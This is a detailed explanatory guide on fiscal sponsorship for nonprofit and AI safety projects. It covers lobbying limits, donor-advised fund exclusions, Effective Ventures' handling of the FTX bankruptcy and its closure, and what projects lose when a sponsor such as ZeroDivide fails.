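Sharing a limit can also help a project. A team that spends $500,000 a year could spend only $100,000 on lobbying as an independent charity. At the same $4 million sponsor, it could legally spend up to $350,000 if no other project lobbied. At a very large sponsor, the limit matters only if many projects want to lobby. Players Philanthropy Fund spent $63.4 million in 2024 and has about 600 projects. If it uses the expenditure test, its $1 million limit comes to about $1,700 per project, compared with about $21,000 for an independent charity the size of its average project. Most of its projects probably don't lobby, but a policy team should get its share of the limit in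 writing before it plans a campaign.

Teams that want to lobby heavily can create a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such an organisation may lobby without limit for its social welfare purpose, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. Mayer (2024), in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics*, explains that the IRS does not attribute its lobbying to a related charity, even if the two share directors, staff and offices. The two organisations must divide shared costs reasonably, and the charity may not pay for anything it could not do itself. An AI policy group could therefore keep its research with a sponsor and employ its lobbyists through a 501(c)(4), though it would have a second organisation to run.

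No 501(c)(3) charity may support or oppose a candidate for public office, however little it spends. Nonprofit Law Blog warns that a sponsor risks its exemption if one of its projects does so. A single post from a project's official account praising a candidate's position on AI might break the rule. Staff can take part in campaigns in their own time, but they should not use the project's name, email or equipment.

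### Donor-advised funds can drop the whole sponsor

A sponsor that obeys all these rules can still lose donations from donor-advised funds, an important source of money. The charities that run these funds own the money in them and can refuse any grant a donor recommends. In August 2026 ProPublica reported that these charities controlled more than $327 billion in 2024 and handled about a quarter of individual giving in the United States.

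ProPublica investigated three of the largest donor-advised funds, Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, after they blocked grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that had received $20 million through them over three years. The Justice Department had charged the center with fraud in April, and it pleaded not guilty. Fidelity told a donor that the center was ineligible during a government investigation, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center*. But months later the center still did not know why the funds had cut it off or how it could become eligible again. Fidelity and DAFgiving360 had kept sending money to a hospital system while a state attorney general was suing it, so a charity cannot easily predict how the funds will apply their policies.

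ProPublica also found 22 charities, each raising at least $1 million a year, that Fidelity had once funded but no longer offered to donors. Of the seven that answered its questions, four said they had received no explanation or an unclear one. Such exclusions are rare. Vanguard Charitable says it denies fewer than 0.5% of donors' recommendations each year.

One of the 22 is the Alliance for Global Justice, a fiscal sponsor in Arizona with roughly 150 projects. Its case shows how much one project can harm the others. A pro-Israel legal group accused one of its projects, the Palestinian prisoner network Samidoun, of links to a militant organisation, which the Alliance denied. In January 2023 the Alliance's card payment processor dropped it without giving a reason. The Alliance and its projects had to rely on cheques and bank transfers, and some projects needed donations to pay their rent, according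 to The Intercept's *The “Pro-Israel” Smear Campaign to Cancel a Global Charity* (2023). By November four payment companies had dropped the Alliance and large grantmakers had promised to stop funding it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Terror-tied charity faces uncertain future* (2023).

The US and Canadian governments designated Samidoun a terrorist organisation in 2024, so the companies had some reason for caution. But most of the Alliance's projects had no connection to Samidoun, and they also lost their card donations. The IRS still lists the Alliance as eligible for deductible gifts.

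None of the charities that ProPublica names works on AI safety, and few AI safety projects attract accusations this serious. But the field's sponsors depend heavily on donor-advised funds. More than half of the grants to Ashgro that Grantable traced came from two charities that run such funds, including Vanguard Charitable. If Vanguard Charitable excluded Ashgro because of one project, Ashgro's other projects would also lose access to Vanguard Charitable's donors. Model C and Model L would not prevent this, because donors would still give through the sponsor.

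Even a separate charity may be at risk if it is closely connected to a controversial one. In 2019, Fidelity and Schwab (now DAFgiving360) banned gifts to charities affiliated with the National Rifle Association (*Fidelity and Schwab Ban Gifts From Donor-Advised Funds to NRA-Affiliated Charities*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019). An independent AI safety group with no such ties would be better protected than a sponsored project, and could at least argue its own case.

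### Does sharing a legal entity make projects too cautious?

Shared risk may also lead projects to decide against some work. A writer named Elizabeth argued this in November 2023 in *EA orgs’ legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*. She had used a sponsor for a short project of her own and thought the arrangement had real benefits. But she argued that when several organisations share a legal entity, a risk that one would happily accept for itself also falls on the others, and the easiest response is for everyone to take fewer risks and publish less.

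Elizabeth thought the need to consult made this worse. Even if every project would accept a risk, someone has to ask them, and the answer is often complicated. Busy people may drop a good idea because discussing it would take too long.

Elizabeth's main example was a leader at an Effective Ventures project who wanted to comment publicly on a controversial subject and was refused permission. When Elizabeth checked the story, the leader was less sure who was at fault. The comments had been angry, and Effective Ventures might have agreed if the leader had kept asking. The leader could not publish a fuller account without checking with colleagues, so Elizabeth wrote about how hard the story had been to tell. Her other examples also came from Effective Ventures, which restricted some speech and fundraising after FTX collapsed.

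Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, replied that he had seen nothing like this at his own sponsor, Rethink Priorities. He blamed Effective Ventures' problems partly on British rules and partly on poor preparation for a disaster. He thought a sponsor sets a minimum standard for finance and operations, where small organisations often fail, and that Rethink Priorities might remove his institute if it handled money badly.

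Gooen also compared sponsors with large companies. Sony would stop a division from selling a shoddy but profitable product that would damage the company's name, yet people generally assume that divisions gain more from belonging to the company than they lose in freedom. He noted that companies rarely seem to spin off a division just to avoid liability.

Elizabeth doubted that Gooen's good experience proved much. As she understood it, Effective Ventures had also approved almost everything until the crisis, and by then it was too late to change the structure. She added that a charity's leaders sometimes want to risk their organisation for the public good, which heads of company departments seldom do.

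The comparison with companies has another weakness. A company's owners receive the profits of every division, so a success in one can make up for a loss in another. Sponsored projects have separate donors and purposes. A research team gains nothing when a policy project at the same sponsor wins a campaign, but it may suffer if the campaign ends in a lawsuit. Companies also often put risky businesses in separate subsidiaries, which limits liability without a spin-off. Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, made a similar point in a personal reply, noting that Model L leaves most liabilities with the project.

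Gooen's point about minimum standards is stronger. Some of the caution that Elizabeth regrets may prevent mistakes, and an anonymous commenter thought that stopping someone from posting angry comments might have been good governance. Projects also don't have to consult each other about everything. If the sponsor decides in advance which publications need review and how quickly it will respond, each project only has to deal with the sponsor. Routine research may need no review.

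It is hard to measure how often sponsorship discourages useful work, because nobody sees the reports that projects never publish. Elizabeth's examples come from one sponsor, mostly during an exceptional crisis, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Jeff Kaufman later added another example, writing that when she published her post, Effective Ventures was already working on the kind of separation she recommended but had not said so publicly.

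Elizabeth concluded that sponsorship makes sense for short projects and new organisations, but probably not for several large organisations in one legal entity. Schmidt Ibáñez thought this "roughly right", depending on the projects' risks and the legal structure. A large organisation also needs a sponsor less, because it can usually afford its own administration. It has more staff and contracts that can cause trouble for the other projects, and more to lose if one of them causes trouble.

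However, a project's size is only a rough guide to whether sponsorship suits it. A three-month investigation of an AI company may expose a sponsor to more risk than ten years of forecasting research. Gooen's institute was small and had no planned end date, and it chose sponsorship after trying independence. Sharing a sponsor works best when projects have similar, modest risks, so that none has to limit its work much for the sake of the others.

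### Why a sponsor may refuse contentious work

A sponsor risks its own reputation, reserves and tax exemption on every Model A project. Nonprofit Law Blog suggests that a sponsor ask whether it would hire the project's director to run one of its own programmes. The sponsor should also check that the work serves its mission and that its staff know how to manage the work's risks.

A sponsor can have good financial reasons to turn down work that a founder thinks is worth the risk. Suppose a team with $300,000 wants to publish an investigation of an AI company, with a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $1 million. A sponsor that could pay the full amount faces an expected loss of $20,000 before insurance. Its 7% fee brings in $21,000 for the year, which also has to cover the team's bookkeeping and payroll processing. If the team were an independent charity, it could lose only its $300,000,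 so its expected loss would be $6,000. The public may benefit greatly from the investigation, but the sponsor earns the same fee whether or not the team publishes.

Founders with contentious plans should therefore describe those plans to the sponsor before joining, since a refusal is much worse halfway through a grant than at the start. They can offer to pay for extra insurance and for a lawyer to review reports about named companies, and they can agree on a deadline for the sponsor's answer. If the sponsor still hesitates, the team can publish the contentious work through a separate entity and keep its ordinary research under Model A.

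## What happened to the projects at Effective Ventures after FTX failed?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Effective Ventures had received millions of dollars that year from FTX and its charitable foundation. It did not go bankrupt, but for months the collapse limited what its projects could say in public and how they could raise money, whether or not they had taken anything from FTX. A year later Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate, which collects the company's assets for its creditors, and then chose to close.

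### Two charities and eleven projects

Until December 2022, Effective Ventures' British charity was the legal parent of its American one, and many projects belonged to both. In November 2022, the two charities hosted eleven named projects and three independent researchers. The projects included 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Centre for the Governance of AI (policy research), BlueDot Impact (online courses), Longview Philanthropy (advice for wealthy donors) and Wytham Abbey (a manor house near Oxford that hosted conferences).

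The charities' combined income rose from £43.5 million in the year to June 2021 to £138.4 million the year after, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022). Their combined budget was more than $100 million, yet neither had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made decisions that an executive would normally make. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects that operated in Britain. The British charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024) by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Neither charity had a policy for what would happen if one project ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others.

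Many of these details come from Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of the American charity in January 2023 and published a long account of its problems in 2024. Robinson wrote that he was speaking for himself, not for either board. He was also judging reforms he had helped carry out, and by then he led the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the projects due to leave. But he admitted to many mistakes, and the Charity Commission reached similar conclusions about the charity's finances and conflicts of interest.

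Two of the five British trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its grant programme, the Future Fund. After the bankruptcy, both stepped back from decisions about FTX, which left three trustees to make them. One of the three resigned in February 2023. Going by Effective Ventures' dates, only two British trustees could make these decisions until a new one joined in late May.

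### Money that never arrived

FTX was a fairly small donor to the British charity. The FTX Foundation gave it about £1.5 million in the year to June 2022 and £2.8 million the year after, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). Each amount was less than 5% of the charity's income that year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave £39 million in the second year. The American charity had received much more from FTX.

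In January 2023, Effective Ventures (2023) said that the British charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations". Robinson later wrote that Effective Ventures had been in a financial crisis at the time, because it had counted on receiving millions more from FTX over the coming years and might have to return what it had already received. The accounts differ partly because the January statement covered only the British charity, while Robinson was describing both charities. But the statement also did not indicate that some individual projects were in serious trouble.

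In 2022, some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they spent the charities' unrestricted funds, which nobody had allocated to them. Robinson calls this a clear mistake.

The British charity's accounts show several funding gaps left by FTX. One was for a house in Oxford, which the charity had bought for accommodation and expected the FTX Foundation to fund. The money never came, and by June 2023 the project's fund was £133,627 in deficit. The charity put the house up for sale, and it sold for £1.2 million, about £200,000 less than its book value, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

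Funding for two youth programmes, the Atlas Fellowship and Project Solve, had gone to the American charity, but some or all of their spending took place in Britain. When FTX collapsed, the American charity set aside the programmes' remaining funding in case it had to give the money back. The British charity then used its unrestricted funds to cover deficits of £1,403,659 at Atlas and £137,524 at Project Solve, which had lost its only donor and closed.

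The total of about £1.5 million was large relative to the British charity's free reserves, meaning unrestricted money not tied up in property or set aside for a particular use. These reserves fell from £11.8 million to £1.6 million that year, mostly because the charity reclassified about £6.8 million held for two of its own projects as restricted. But the money it spent on Atlas and Project Solve was also no longer available to its other projects in an emergency.

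One reader of Robinson's account pointed out that the cryptocurrency Ethereum had lost about three-fifths of its market value in the year before FTX collapsed, so FTX might have cut its donations even without the fraud. Another reader thought that depending so heavily on future gifts from one company was a serious misjudgement.

### How the bankruptcy reached the other projects

The first danger was a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate demands that recipients return money the company paid them before it went bankrupt. Gifts are especially vulnerable to clawbacks because the company received nothing of value in return, and a charity may have to repay them even if it knew nothing of any fraud. The estate would make its claim against the charity that hosted a project, so if the project had already spent its FTX grant, the charity would have to find the money elsewhere.

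The British trustees set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity still held from FTX. They also asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", because knowingly moving the proceeds of a crime may itself be a crime. The agency granted it. These steps protected the charity but did not settle how much the FTX estate would demand.

In the first weeks, the two charities required staff and trustees at every project to get central approval for any public comment on FTX, because of the threat of a lawsuit. They relaxed the rule slightly in late December 2022. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX, and by 2024 the rule covered little more than the settlement and the legal structure.

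The legal reason for a common rule was that if an employee of one project published something inaccurate about FTX, the estate's lawyers could use it against the whole charity. Having charities in both the United States and Britain made this harder to manage, because the two countries have different rules on legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. Staff could lose that protection by sharing legal advice with the sister charity.

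Robinson and his colleagues were fairly sure at the time that the policy was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary. But learning enough law to write a better policy took time, and the people who could have done it were dealing with other emergencies. MacAskill tried several times to publish his thoughts on FTX, but the lawyers strongly advised the charities not to allow it. Some staff stayed quiet even after the rules loosened, because they were frightened or unsure what they could say.

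Robinson is unsure whether a strict policy was a mistake. He thinks it may have prevented lawsuits, but also that it damaged trust in effective altruism's leaders and made it harder for people to understand what had happened. Elizabeth criticized shared legal entities partly because of this silence.

The charities also restricted some fundraising. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, wrote that his team had been told to pause all its campaigns for the giving season, the weeks before the new year when many people decide on their donations. He blamed a cautious general rule and a board that had no time to review exceptions. He later stressed that the team had paused the campaigns, not cancelled them, but he thought the pause and the crisis itself had significantly reduced the number of pledges.

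One critic told Freeman that lawyers were not qualified to weigh a legal risk to Effective Ventures against the good that new pledges could do for very poor people. The critic could understand why a charity that might become insolvent would stop asking for donations to its own funds, but not why Giving What We Can should stop encouraging people to give to an outside charity, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. The objection is strong, and no public explanation from Effective Ventures answers it in any detail.

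The crisis was also expensive. According to Effective Ventures, the British charity spent £1.94 million on professional fees in the year to June 2023 and £1.74 million the year after. Some of this probably paid for other work, such as new policies and preparations for projects to leave. The charity charges its central costs to its projects, so a project that had never dealt with FTX could still have to pay part of these fees.

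Trustees' time was scarce too. Even after the charities hired chief executives, each board met for an hour twice a week for many months, on top of its other work. Time spent on the bankruptcy would have left trustees less time for a dozen projects' budgets and plans. At the end of December 2022, someone told Robinson they were about to take their first day off since the collapse.

### What the settlements cost

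The two charities agreed to pay the FTX estate $26,786,503, the total they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, so the American one must have paid about $22.5 million. The British charity reached its settlement in November 2023, and Robinson announced both settlements that December.

The estate gave the charities no discount, so they mainly gained certainty. According to Effective Ventures, the British charity received a general release from all possible claims by the estate in return for its payment. The charity's trustees took independent legal advice before agreeing. They might have kept some of the money by fighting the claim, but they would have spent more on lawyers and left every project under threat for longer.

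Robinson said that the settlement money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported its new use. Projects that were raising money could therefore assure donors that new gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

### What two investigations found

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud for which a court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000.

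The finding is reassuring, but it covers only whether people knew of a crime, and people can miss warning signs or handle a conflict of interest badly without knowing of one. Effective Ventures also chose and paid the investigators, and it did not publish their report. Robinson wrote that publishing the report could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive important legal protections. Some members of the effective altruism community asked for a second, public investigation. Robinson doubted that it would uncover much, because the people who knew most had legal and personal reasons not to cooperate.

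The investigation also affected when the boards changed. In *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, an online discussion of the charities' leadership, someone replied on behalf of the American board that it was waiting for Mintz before deciding whether to remove anyone over FTX, to avoid a rushed decision with incomplete information. Meanwhile, Beckstead and MacAskill remained on the British board but could not take part in a large share of its work. Beckstead left in August 2023 and MacAskill in September.

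The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and published its report in May 2024. It concluded that, in responding to FTX's collapse, the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly", protected the charity's funds and complied with their legal duties. It found no evidence that conflicts of interest over FTX's donations had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

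The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before the collapse. Because two trustees were connected to FTX's philanthropy, it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose them. It had financial policies but did not always follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. The charity had revised its safeguarding policies after a separate complaint about a trustee, but the Commission thought they could be stronger.

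Effective Ventures (2024) responded that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing" and welcomed the conclusion that the trustees had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". It left out the first half of the Commission's sentence, which says the inquiry had highlighted weaknesses in the charity and its governance. The Commission's remit covered only the British charity, not the American one, which returned five times as much money.

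### Reforms

Effective Ventures made most of its reforms before the Commission reported, and Robinson says none of them came from the Commission's recommendations. The British charity appointed Howie Lempel as its first chief executive five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Robinson joined the American charity less than two months later. Both charities hired more lawyers and more experienced finance staff.

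The boards also changed completely. All five people who were British trustees in November 2022 had left by the end of March 2024. The reasons included burnout, disagreements with other leaders and the complaint that had prompted the safeguarding review. In choosing their successors, the boards put more weight on operational experience and less on philosophy or knowledge of effective altruism.

In December 2022 the British charity gave up its legal control of the American one, and the two later signed an agreement on how they would share resources and information. The auditors qualified their opinion on the British charity's accounts for that year because the accounts left out the American charity's results up to the date of the separation, which should have been included.

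Three of the new rules are particularly relevant to other sponsors:

- Delegation. In early 2023 the British charity adopted a formal document setting out which powers the board gives to the chief executive and to each project's leader.
- Runway. Projects must keep enough money to wind down in an orderly way if their funding stops. The charities also set clearer conditions for when a project may spend money, so that it could not rely on a promise as some had done with FTX.
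- Donor checks. Staff check the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to either charity or one of its projects. The charities also keep a central list of people whose money they will not accept.

The donor checks would probably not have stopped the FTX donations. The charities' screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had not yet been charged. Robinson thinks only a financial audit by experts could have revealed the fraud, and a charity can rarely demand such an audit from a donor. The runway rule would have been more useful because it works no matter why a donor stops giving.

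A project with money in two legal entities can be well funded overall and still run short in one of them. Some projects at Effective Ventures dealt with this by swapping money held in Britain for money held in America. With the donor's permission, the Centre for Effective Altruism transferred about £2 million at the British charity to 80,000 Hours and £1.3 million to the Forethought Foundation, and each transferred an equal amount back at the American charity. The swaps left each project's total funds unchanged but let 80,000 Hours and Forethought pay their British staff for longer.

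Readers disagreed about another of Robinson's lessons, that effective altruism organisations should value professional experience more and shared values less. One commenter who had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts listed its major problems to support the case, but found that experts had done better on some and insiders on about as many. A second commenter had tried the same exercise, with similar results. Another reader objected that experts who arrive during a crisis have to work within a system others designed, so the comparison may underestimate the value of hiring them earlier.

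### Why Effective Ventures chose to close

The British trustees decided in November 2023, the same month as their settlement, that all the projects should leave, and the American board made the same decision. By then the immediate legal threat was over and many of the reforms were in place, so the boards could have kept the projects and run the sponsor better than before.

Robinson gives several reasons why they did not. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Some depended on public outreach and wanted to speak freely, while others had little use for publicity and preferred to avoid the risk, so no single policy suited them all. Effective Ventures had never told projects how much risk it was willing to accept, so the new rules seemed arbitrary to projects that had joined under the old ones. A large charity with many activities is also a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a small one.

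The boards also had too little time for each project. Trustees spent more hours on Effective Ventures than most charity trustees spend on their charities, but they had to divide those hours among many projects. Robinson thought a project would benefit from having its own board. He also cited the work of coordinating two boards and two chief executives, and the reputation Effective Ventures had acquired.

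Robinson still sees a need for fiscal sponsors in the field, but would rather someone built a new one than repaired Effective Ventures. That is a reasonable judgement about an organisation whose main projects had outgrown it. It is a weaker argument against sponsorship in general, and Robinson acknowledges that independence is especially burdensome for smaller projects.

Some of the projects' leaders were positive about Effective Ventures despite its closure. Several told Robinson during the crisis that joining had been a good choice, though they may have spoken more gently to a colleague than they would have to an outsider. Outside organisations also kept asking to join. Although campaigns had been interrupted, Freeman later publicly praised the team for handling a very complex situation with integrity and for helping Giving What We Can set up its own governance.

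### How far the closure has got

The boards expected the projects to leave within one to two years, but the closure has taken longer. Seven of the eleven named projects left the British charity between February 2024 and April 2025, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. The Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds remained and planned to merge on 1 July 2025. In Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), signed in January 2026, the trustees expected the remaining projects to leave within the coming year and the charity itself to close "in 2026 or beyond". The previous two reports had given the date as 2025 or beyond.

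The table shows how the British charity has shrunk.

| Year to June | Income | Professional fees | Free reserves | Average number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £62.0 million | £1.94 million | £1.58 million | 102 |
| 2024 | £31.7 million | £1.74 million | −£1.34 million | 109 |
| 2025 | £12.1 million | £0.51 million | £0.06 million | 68 |

The trustees decided to close the charity, so its accounts no longer assume that it will continue to operate. This does not mean it was insolvent. In June 2025 it had £17.8 million in net funds and owed £0.7 million.

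But very little of that money was available for general use. About £11.7 million was restricted, and nearly all the rest was the value of Wytham Abbey. The free reserves of £62,563 would have covered about five days of the charity's central costs. EA Funds' operating budget had a deficit of £141,442, which the Centre for Effective Altruism was to cover after the merger. So even after the reforms, the charity had let a project run a deficit, though this time with a plan to repay it.

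The largest loss of the closure came from Wytham Abbey and was unrelated to FTX. Effective Ventures bought the house in April 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, and decided to sell it in 2024 after the project failed to meet its main funders' standards for further support. It first asked for what it had paid, but reduced the price on the advice of property valuers and recorded a loss of £8.6 million, more than twice what the British charity returned to the FTX estate. The sale was completed in November 2025 for £6 million. While the house was on the market, the charity spent about £280,000 from its central funds on running it.

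By February 2026, Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) had described the closure as delayed. The latest accounts on Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* page, filed the same month, run to June 2025. The charity is still registered, and the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* lists three trustees. If the charity keeps to its usual schedule, its accounts for the year to June 2026 will appear in early 2027 and should show whether the last projects have left.

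### Which harms came from sponsorship itself?

Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million mainly because it had accepted FTX's money. If every project had been an independent charity, those that had received FTX grants could have faced the same demand. Sponsorship extended the consequences to projects that had received no FTX money. As independent charities, they would have had no reason to set funds aside, ask a lawyer before publishing a blog post or help pay for an investigation. Even an excellent Model A sponsor would have exposed its projects to some of these burdens.

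The projects spent promised money because of weak management. A sponsor can prevent this with one rule and a finance officer who enforces it. Effective Ventures could also have appointed chief executives, obtained the missing disclosures from trustees and hired more lawyers before November 2022. Robinson writes that the boards had begun to discuss reforms but had done little about them. The delay raised the cost, since outside lawyers cost more than employed ones, and more still for urgent work.

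Legal risk and understaffing both contributed to the restrictions on speech and fundraising. A sponsor facing a large legal claim has good reason to control statements about it, and its projects have to accept some loss of freedom. But the restrictions lasted longer and covered more than they needed to, because too few people had the time or legal knowledge to narrow them. The pause at Giving What We Can is probably the clearest example. If the British charity had had a full-time chief executive and a lawyer who knew the project, it might have approved a pledge campaign for outside charities within days.

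Some of the trouble came from Effective Ventures' use of separate legal entities in Britain and America, a structure many sponsors do not share. Atlas and Project Solve ran deficits in Britain partly because their money was in America. Two boards had to agree on policies, and lawyers had to consider two sets of rules on legal privilege. A sponsor with one legal entity and an employer of record for foreign staff would avoid most of these problems, though it could not offer donors tax relief in both countries.

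Sponsorship also gave some projects protection they would have lacked alone. The British charity's reserve covered more than £1.5 million of deficits at Atlas and Project Solve, and shared lawyers negotiated with the estate on behalf of projects that could not have afforded their own. The projects that had taken FTX's money benefited most.

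## What happens to a project's money when its sponsor fails?

Effective Ventures chose to close while it was solvent, so its projects could leave with their remaining money. Some other sponsors spent their projects' money on their own costs before the projects noticed, and those projects lost most of it. None of the failed sponsors described here worked on AI safety, but sponsors in every field hold their projects' money in much the same way.

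### How a balance can disappear

A project's balance is usually just an entry in the sponsor's books. Many sponsors keep their own money and all their projects' money in one bank account and track each project's share in accounting software. When a foundation sends $300,000 for the three researchers in California, London and Prague, the bank balance and the project's recorded balance both rise by $300,000. The sponsor may not lawfully spend that money on anything else, but nothing at the bank prevents it from doing so.

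Suppose the sponsor's fees fall $20,000 a month short of its rent and salaries. Once its unrestricted funds run out, it can stop paying its staff or pay them from the shared account. If it uses the shared account, the bank balance falls but the projects' recorded balances stay the same. The researchers still see $300,000 in their online portal, and they can spend it as long as new grants to other projects keep arriving. After four years, the sponsor is $960,000 short.

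The gap shows up on the sponsor's balance sheet. A charity's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes, and US charities report the restricted part separately. If a sponsor has $2 million and no debts, but should be holding $3 million in restricted funds, its unrestricted net assets are −$1 million. A negative figure strongly suggests the sponsor has been spending projects' money on its own costs.

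A sponsor can get into this position without meaning to. One cause is low fees, which leave many small sponsors unable to recover their full costs. Another is funding that arrives only after the work is done, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* (2022) warns. If a project spends $200,000 on a government contract before the agency pays, a sponsor without reserves has to cover the bills with other projects' grants. The managers may think of this as a short loan, but it becomes a loss if the agency refuses to pay or the sponsor never submits the claim.

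### Dividing $2 million among ten projects

Suppose a sponsor owes ten projects $3 million and has $2 million in the bank. If the projects share the loss in proportion to their balances, each recovers two-thirds of its money. The three researchers get $200,000 of their $300,000, even if they managed their own budget perfectly.

The sponsor will probably owe money to others as well. The table assumes that a landlord, a law firm and several suppliers together claim $500,000. It leaves out the cost of the liquidation, which would reduce every figure.

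| Who has priority | Recovery per dollar | On a $750,000 balance | On a $300,000 balance | On a $120,000 balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The projects | 67 cents | $500,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Nobody; all claims rank equally | 57 cents | $429,000 | $171,000 | $69,000 |
| The other creditors | 50 cents | $375,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |

The projects' best argument for priority is that the sponsor holds restricted money in trust for the donor's purpose, so the sponsor's creditors have no right to it. In the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment* (2022), a failed sponsor, ZeroDivide, agreed as part of a settlement that its assets had always been subject to a charitable trust. US bankruptcy law also generally excludes property that a debtor holds in trust for others from what creditors can divide.

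However, the claimant has to show which money is held in trust. This is simple if the sponsor kept it in a separate account. If the sponsor mixed it with general funds, the claimant has to trace it, and US courts often limit the claim to the lowest balance the account reached after the money went in. If the account fell to $400,000 in March and new grants later brought it back up to $2 million, projects whose money arrived before March could trace at most $400,000 between them. They might have to claim the rest as unsecured creditors, like the sponsor's landlord. A project whose grant arrived after the low point could recover much more.

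The risk to a project's money also depends on its legal form. A Model A project is part of the sponsor, so it may be unable to sue for its own balance and may have to rely on its donors or the state attorney general. A Model C project is a separate legal entity and can make a claim under the grant agreement. Money the sponsor has already paid it is in its own bank account, so only the unpaid part is directly at risk, but a bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments the sponsor made shortly before it failed.

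### ZeroDivide and Renaissance Journalism

An official in the California Attorney General's office called the diversion of money at fiscal sponsors an issue "many regulators are now seeing regularly", according to LexBlog. One of the best-documented cases is ZeroDivide, a San Francisco charity founded in 1998 that brought technology to low-income communities and raised more than $50 million over its lifetime. It also sponsored Renaissance Journalism, which supports reporting on inequality.

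According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Stipulated Judgment Against ZeroDivide for Misspending Donations* (2022), six funders, including the Ford Foundation and the California Endowment, gave ZeroDivide restricted grants between 2014 and 2016. The grants were for Renaissance Journalism and for Digital Bridge, a programme that helped nonprofits and libraries use new technology. As its unrestricted income shrank, ZeroDivide allegedly spent about $606,000 of the grants on other programmes and on staff who did not work on either funded project. The state also accused it of keeping inaccurate accounts and failing to file required annual reports.

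ZeroDivide collapsed abruptly in spring 2016 without explanation. About $530,000 of the missing money was for Renaissance Journalism, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *State Punishes Grant Maker That Misused More Than $600,000* (2022). The state alleged that ZeroDivide's board had received budget documents that revealed the problem and a presentation on the risks of "dipping further into restricted funds".

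The state sued in April 2022 and settled within days. ZeroDivide, its directors and its officers denied the allegations and admitted no liability, but agreed to a judgment with these terms:

- They would pay $326,008 in damages to Community Initiatives, Renaissance Journalism's new sponsor, which could use the money only for that project.
- They would pay the state $138,525, made up of $100,000 in legal costs, $30,000 in penalties and $8,525 in late filing fees.
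- The directors would dissolve ZeroDivide and send anything left after its debts to Community Initiatives, again only for Renaissance Journalism.
- For three years, the former chief executive and chief financial officer could not lead a charity or manage charitable money in California.

The damages cover about 62% of what Renaissance Journalism lost, and they came six years later, apparently without interest. Its leaders still called the outcome a major victory. A state spokesman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the directors' and officers' liability insurer would pay the damages and the other fees. ZeroDivide was insolvent, so without that policy the project would have had to collect from individuals. A project should therefore ask whether its sponsor has such insurance, though an insurer may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

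Gene Takagi, a lawyer for nonprofits, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the judgment should be a warning even to charities that intend to repay what they borrow from restricted funds.

### The International Humanities Center

The International Humanities Center, a California sponsor with more than 200 mostly activist projects, showed signs of trouble years before it failed. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act* (2012) traces the collapse through the Center's tax returns, letters to projects and interviews with project leaders. The Center's unrestricted net assets fell from about −$300,000 at the beginning of 2008 to −$614,000 at the end of the year, by which time the restricted funds it should have been holding had grown to about $1.56 million.

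At the end of 2009 the Center had $456,222 in cash and savings against about $1.55 million in restricted funds, or 29 cents for every restricted dollar, down from 83 cents a year earlier. Some of the shortfall may have been grants that donors had promised but not yet paid, so the ratio doesn't prove that the money was gone. It was still a good reason to ask questions, and the Center operated for another two years.

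The projects noticed a problem only when payments slowed. A biological research station in Panama had usually received money on the day it asked, but from May 2011 it waited two or three weeks or longer. On 15 December the Center's executive director wrote to some of the projects, but not all, that the Center had a considerable deficit. A month later he told only some of the projects that it would soon close. Small charities often receive most of their donations in December, so the Center may have been taking in the year's largest gifts while already unable to pay its projects.

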